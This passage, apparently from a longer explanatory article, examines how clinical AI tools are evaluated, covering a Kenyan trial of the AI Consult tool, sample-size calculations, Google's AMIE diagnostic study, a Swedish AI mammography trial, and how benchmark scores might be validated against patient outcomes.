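The ratings clearly favoured the tool, but treatment failure did not differ significantly, occurring in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These raw rates slightly favour the group without the tool, while the odds ratio of 0.77, which adjusts for differences between clinics and officers, favours the tool. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the group without it. If treatment fails more often at clinics like that one, regardless of who provides it, the raw rates could hide a benefit, although an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is only weak evidence of one.

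Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients needed depends on how common the outcome is and how much the tool changes it. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates in two groups of equal size:

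patients per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

To detect a fall in treatment failure from 4% to 3%, a trial needs 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 5,300 patients in each group. The factor 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none.

| Failure without the tool | Failure with the tool | Patients per group |
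|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 900 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| 4% | 3.5% | 22,700 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 10,800 |

A study needs roughly four times as many patients to detect an improvement of half a percentage point as to detect one of a full point. A study of sicker patients needs fewer, because the same relative improvement prevents more failures.

The formula assumes that patients' results are independent, but patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so Agweyu and colleagues planned for 1.5 times as many patients. They designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which would require the tool to prevent half of them. Their estimate is closer to a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Detecting that would take about 16,000 patients per group with the same allowance, more than three times as many as they had.

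Rarer outcomes need still larger trials. Only 27 hospital admissions and six deaths occurred in the trial. Two outside academics calculated that detecting a modest change in the rate of such events could take more than 100,000 patients. The team decided not to extend the trial.

### Other explanations for the missing effect

An earlier study in the same clinics suggests that even if such ratings were accurate, an improvement in them would be hard to see in patient outcomes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult. The researchers came from OpenAI, Nairobi County and Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found about 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The reported figures imply that they found a treatment error in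 about 57% of the rated visits without it.

In the later trial, only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, so most of the errors that raters identify must do no visible harm within two weeks. If such errors caused every failure and the tool prevented 13% of the harmful errors, failures would fall from 2% to about 1.7%. A trial would need more than 40,000 patients per group to detect that change.

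The ratings may also partly reflect the model's writing rather than better care, because officers could copy parts of its advice into their notes. Korom and colleagues found that by the end of the study, notes were about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. In the trial, counts of prescriptions and diagnoses showed no clear improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the care of high blood pressure, though some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients.

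The University of Birmingham, where some of the researchers work, announced the result under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, which equates the higher ratings with better decisions. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji is more cautious about the same result. He compares it with decades of hospital quality programmes, in which improving measurable steps of care did not necessarily help patients.

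Third, better advice may not have led to better treatment. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 72% of cases. Korom and colleagues had found that treatment errors fell by 12.7% once the clinics actively encouraged officers to use the tool, compared with 4.3% before. The trial added no incentives or enforcement, so it measured the tool's effect in ordinary use rather than what its advice could achieve.

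The control group may also have learned from the tool. The earlier study ended on 18 April 2025, and the trial began four days later in a network that included the same clinics. Korom and colleagues had found that officers with the tool learned to avoid triggering red alerts. If some of those officers were assigned to work without it in the trial, they probably kept part of what they had learned, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

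All of these explanations could be partly true, and the trial cannot separate them. The small number of failures alone would be enough to explain the result. The trial is therefore poor evidence that the ratings were wrong, though it does not confirm them.

### When an outcome depends on opinion

Some outcomes depend on judgment almost as much as a rubric does. A death needs little interpretation, but the six physicians on the Kenyan panel had to decide whether a prescription was inappropriate or a diagnosis had been missed. If they all made the same mistake, blinding would not correct it.

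Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading measure of care. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received medication the physician raters judged inappropriate sought care elsewhere after the visit, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. The first group may have been satisfied because they got the drugs they wanted. A tool that stops officers from prescribing needless antibiotics could therefore increase visits to other clinics while improving care.

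Researchers can reduce both problems by reporting each part of a combined outcome separately. Admissions and deaths depend least on opinion, but they are also the rarest.

### A diagnostic chatbot in a Boston clinic

In the Kenyan trial, the model only checked the officers' work. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that questioned patients itself. Google's AMIE, built on Gemini 2.5 models, held text conversations with 100 adults up to five days before their urgent appointments at a primary care clinic. It asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. The patient's clinician then received a transcript and summary.

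Eight weeks after the visit, three internists reviewed each patient's record, including later tests and specialists' notes, and settled on a final diagnosis without seeing AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's list contained that diagnosis or something very close for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who attended their appointment. Its first suggestion matched for 55 (56%).

Diagnostic tests had confirmed the final diagnosis in only 46 of the 98 cases. In most of the others, the final diagnosis was what the clinician had concluded at the visit, often because the illness went away without further tests. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list first, and clinicians who had read the material reported in 57% of surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Some of the agreement between AMIE's list and the final diagnoses may come from AMIE's influence on the clinician, even though the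 reviewers never saw the list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for the unconfirmed diagnoses, but those cases may also have been easier to diagnose.

The study also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians'. The researchers shortened the lists of diagnoses to equal length and put the plans in the same format. Eight internists then rated them, with three internists for each case. The ratings did not differ significantly for the quality of the diagnoses or the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the internists rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

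The clinicians had also examined the patients and could read their records, while AMIE had only the conversation. The blinding was incomplete. Raters guessed who had written the material in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases).

A feasibility study tests whether people can carry out a procedure and whether obvious problems appear. In this one, 100 of the 114 patients who began a conversation finished it. Getting the transcript to the clinician in time was a practical obstacle. In 16 of the 60 surveys returned, clinicians reported that they had not had a chance to read it.

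None of the 100 conversations met the criteria for being stopped, but with a sample that size, the true rate of such conversations could still be as high as about 3%. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints.

The study cannot show whether AMIE improved patients' health, because every participant used it and there was no comparison group. The researchers also withheld AMIE's full management plans from patients and clinicians, so the plans were rated but could not affect patients' outcomes.

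### Later cancers in a screening trial

A much larger trial, in breast screening, measured an outcome that depends little on the radiologists' opinions. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports on 105,934 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them look for cancer.

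The main outcome was interval cancer, which is cancer diagnosed after a screening that did not find it and before the next one, or within two years of the last screening. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin.

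ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. But the interval also allows for an 18% increase. The rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, a difference of only 11. By the formula above, a trial would need almost 600,000 women per group to have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction of that size.

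The AI group had significantly higher sensitivity, 80.5% against 73.8%, with the same specificity. If interval cancers are the only ones that screening missed, these percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer.

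Many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. Finding them early may still save lives, but showing this would take longer follow-up. The count of later cancers matters because the higher sensitivity alone could not have revealed the difference.

### Trials and the replacement of models

The Swedish trial recruited women in 2021 and 2022, and *The Lancet* published these results in January 2026. Much of that delay was unavoidable because the outcome takes two years to observe. Treatment failure appears sooner. At the Kenyan clinics' enrolment rate of about 800 patients a week, a trial designed to detect a fall in treatment failure from 4% to 3% could recruit the 16,000 patients it needs, including the allowance for clustering, in about 20 weeks.

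Publication took longer than the trial. The last Kenyan patient enrolled in July 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. By then, Feng and colleagues were comparing clinical tools with GPT-5.5, a model several generations newer than GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

Changing the model during a trial keeps the tool current but makes the result harder to interpret. The team in the Boston study replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 conversations because responses were slow. The reported accuracy is therefore an average over two models. A trial could instead assign clinicians at random to different models. Korom and colleagues report that AI Consult can run on any general model, so it would allow this. But each comparison would need thousands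 of patients, and many more if the models differed only slightly.

### Validating a benchmark against outcomes

Clinical trials are too slow to test every new model, but they could test whether a benchmark's scores predict patient outcomes. If the scores do, researchers can use the benchmark to compare later models within days.

In an example from medical education, *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared newly trained hospital physicians' test results with their patients' outcomes. The study covered nearly 7,000 physicians and half a million hospital stays, according to the American Board of Internal Medicine's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024). The board runs the examination, so it has an interest in the result.

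Becker's Hospital Review's *High board exam scores linked to reduced patient deaths* reports that patients of physicians in the top quarter of exam scores had 8% lower mortality within seven days and 9.3% fewer readmissions. Supervisors' ratings of the same physicians, including ratings of their medical knowledge, were not associated with these outcomes. According to ABIM, a later study of more than 4,000 hospital physicians used a different knowledge test and also found that seven-day mortality was 8% lower among patients of the top quarter than among patients of the bottom quarter.

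A test with an answer key therefore predicted outcomes better than the opinions of experts who had worked with the doctors. This result doesn't validate the same kind of test for language models. Doctors who know more medicine may also be more careful or better at examining patients, and those skills may account for part of the association. A model can answer nearly every test question correctly without those skills. Physicians with high scores may also work in better hospitals, and an observational study can only partly adjust for that.

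For models, the most direct test would have four steps:

1. Researchers choose several systems with clearly different benchmark scores.
2. Chance decides which system each clinician uses.
3. Assistants who don't know the assignment record what happens to the patients.
4. The researchers check whether the systems with higher scores also have better outcomes.

With only three systems, the scores and the outcomes would rank them in the same order by chance one time in six, so the size of the differences matters too. Using the same interface for every system would prevent a clearer display or faster responses from deciding the result.

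A cheaper method is to score individual plans and compare the outcomes of patients whose plans scored high and low. This comparison can mislead because seriously ill patients need complicated plans, which are easier to get wrong, and they also do worse whatever the plan. If a study has already randomly assigned the use of an AI tool, its data can help separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the illness. If the ratings measure something that matters to patients, the tool should improve outcomes most for the conditions in which it raises the ratings most.

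Within a year of publishing the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the officers' notes, the model's advice, the panel's ratings of the 2,000 visits and the patients' outcomes. Other researchers could then make a first attempt by applying a rubric or a model judge to the same visits and checking whether its scores predict failure better than the panel's ratings do.

At a failure rate of about 2%, however, those 2,000 visits would include only about 40 failures. If half the plans scored high and half scored low, researchers could reliably detect a link only if failures were about two and a half times as common after low-scoring plans. The same panel also judged the plans and the failures, so admissions, deaths and return visits would be a better test than the combined outcome.

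Any validation also applies only to the range of scores in the trial. Suppose plans that score 70% lead to fewer failures than plans that score 50%. The difference may come from basic steps that every specialist recognises, such as measuring blood pressure or ordering an urgent scan. A plan that scores 95% may differ from one that scores 85% only on points where the panel is unsure or wrong, and the higher score may then bring patients no benefit. To find out, researchers would have to compare two high-scoring systems directly, in an even larger trial because the difference in outcomes would be small.
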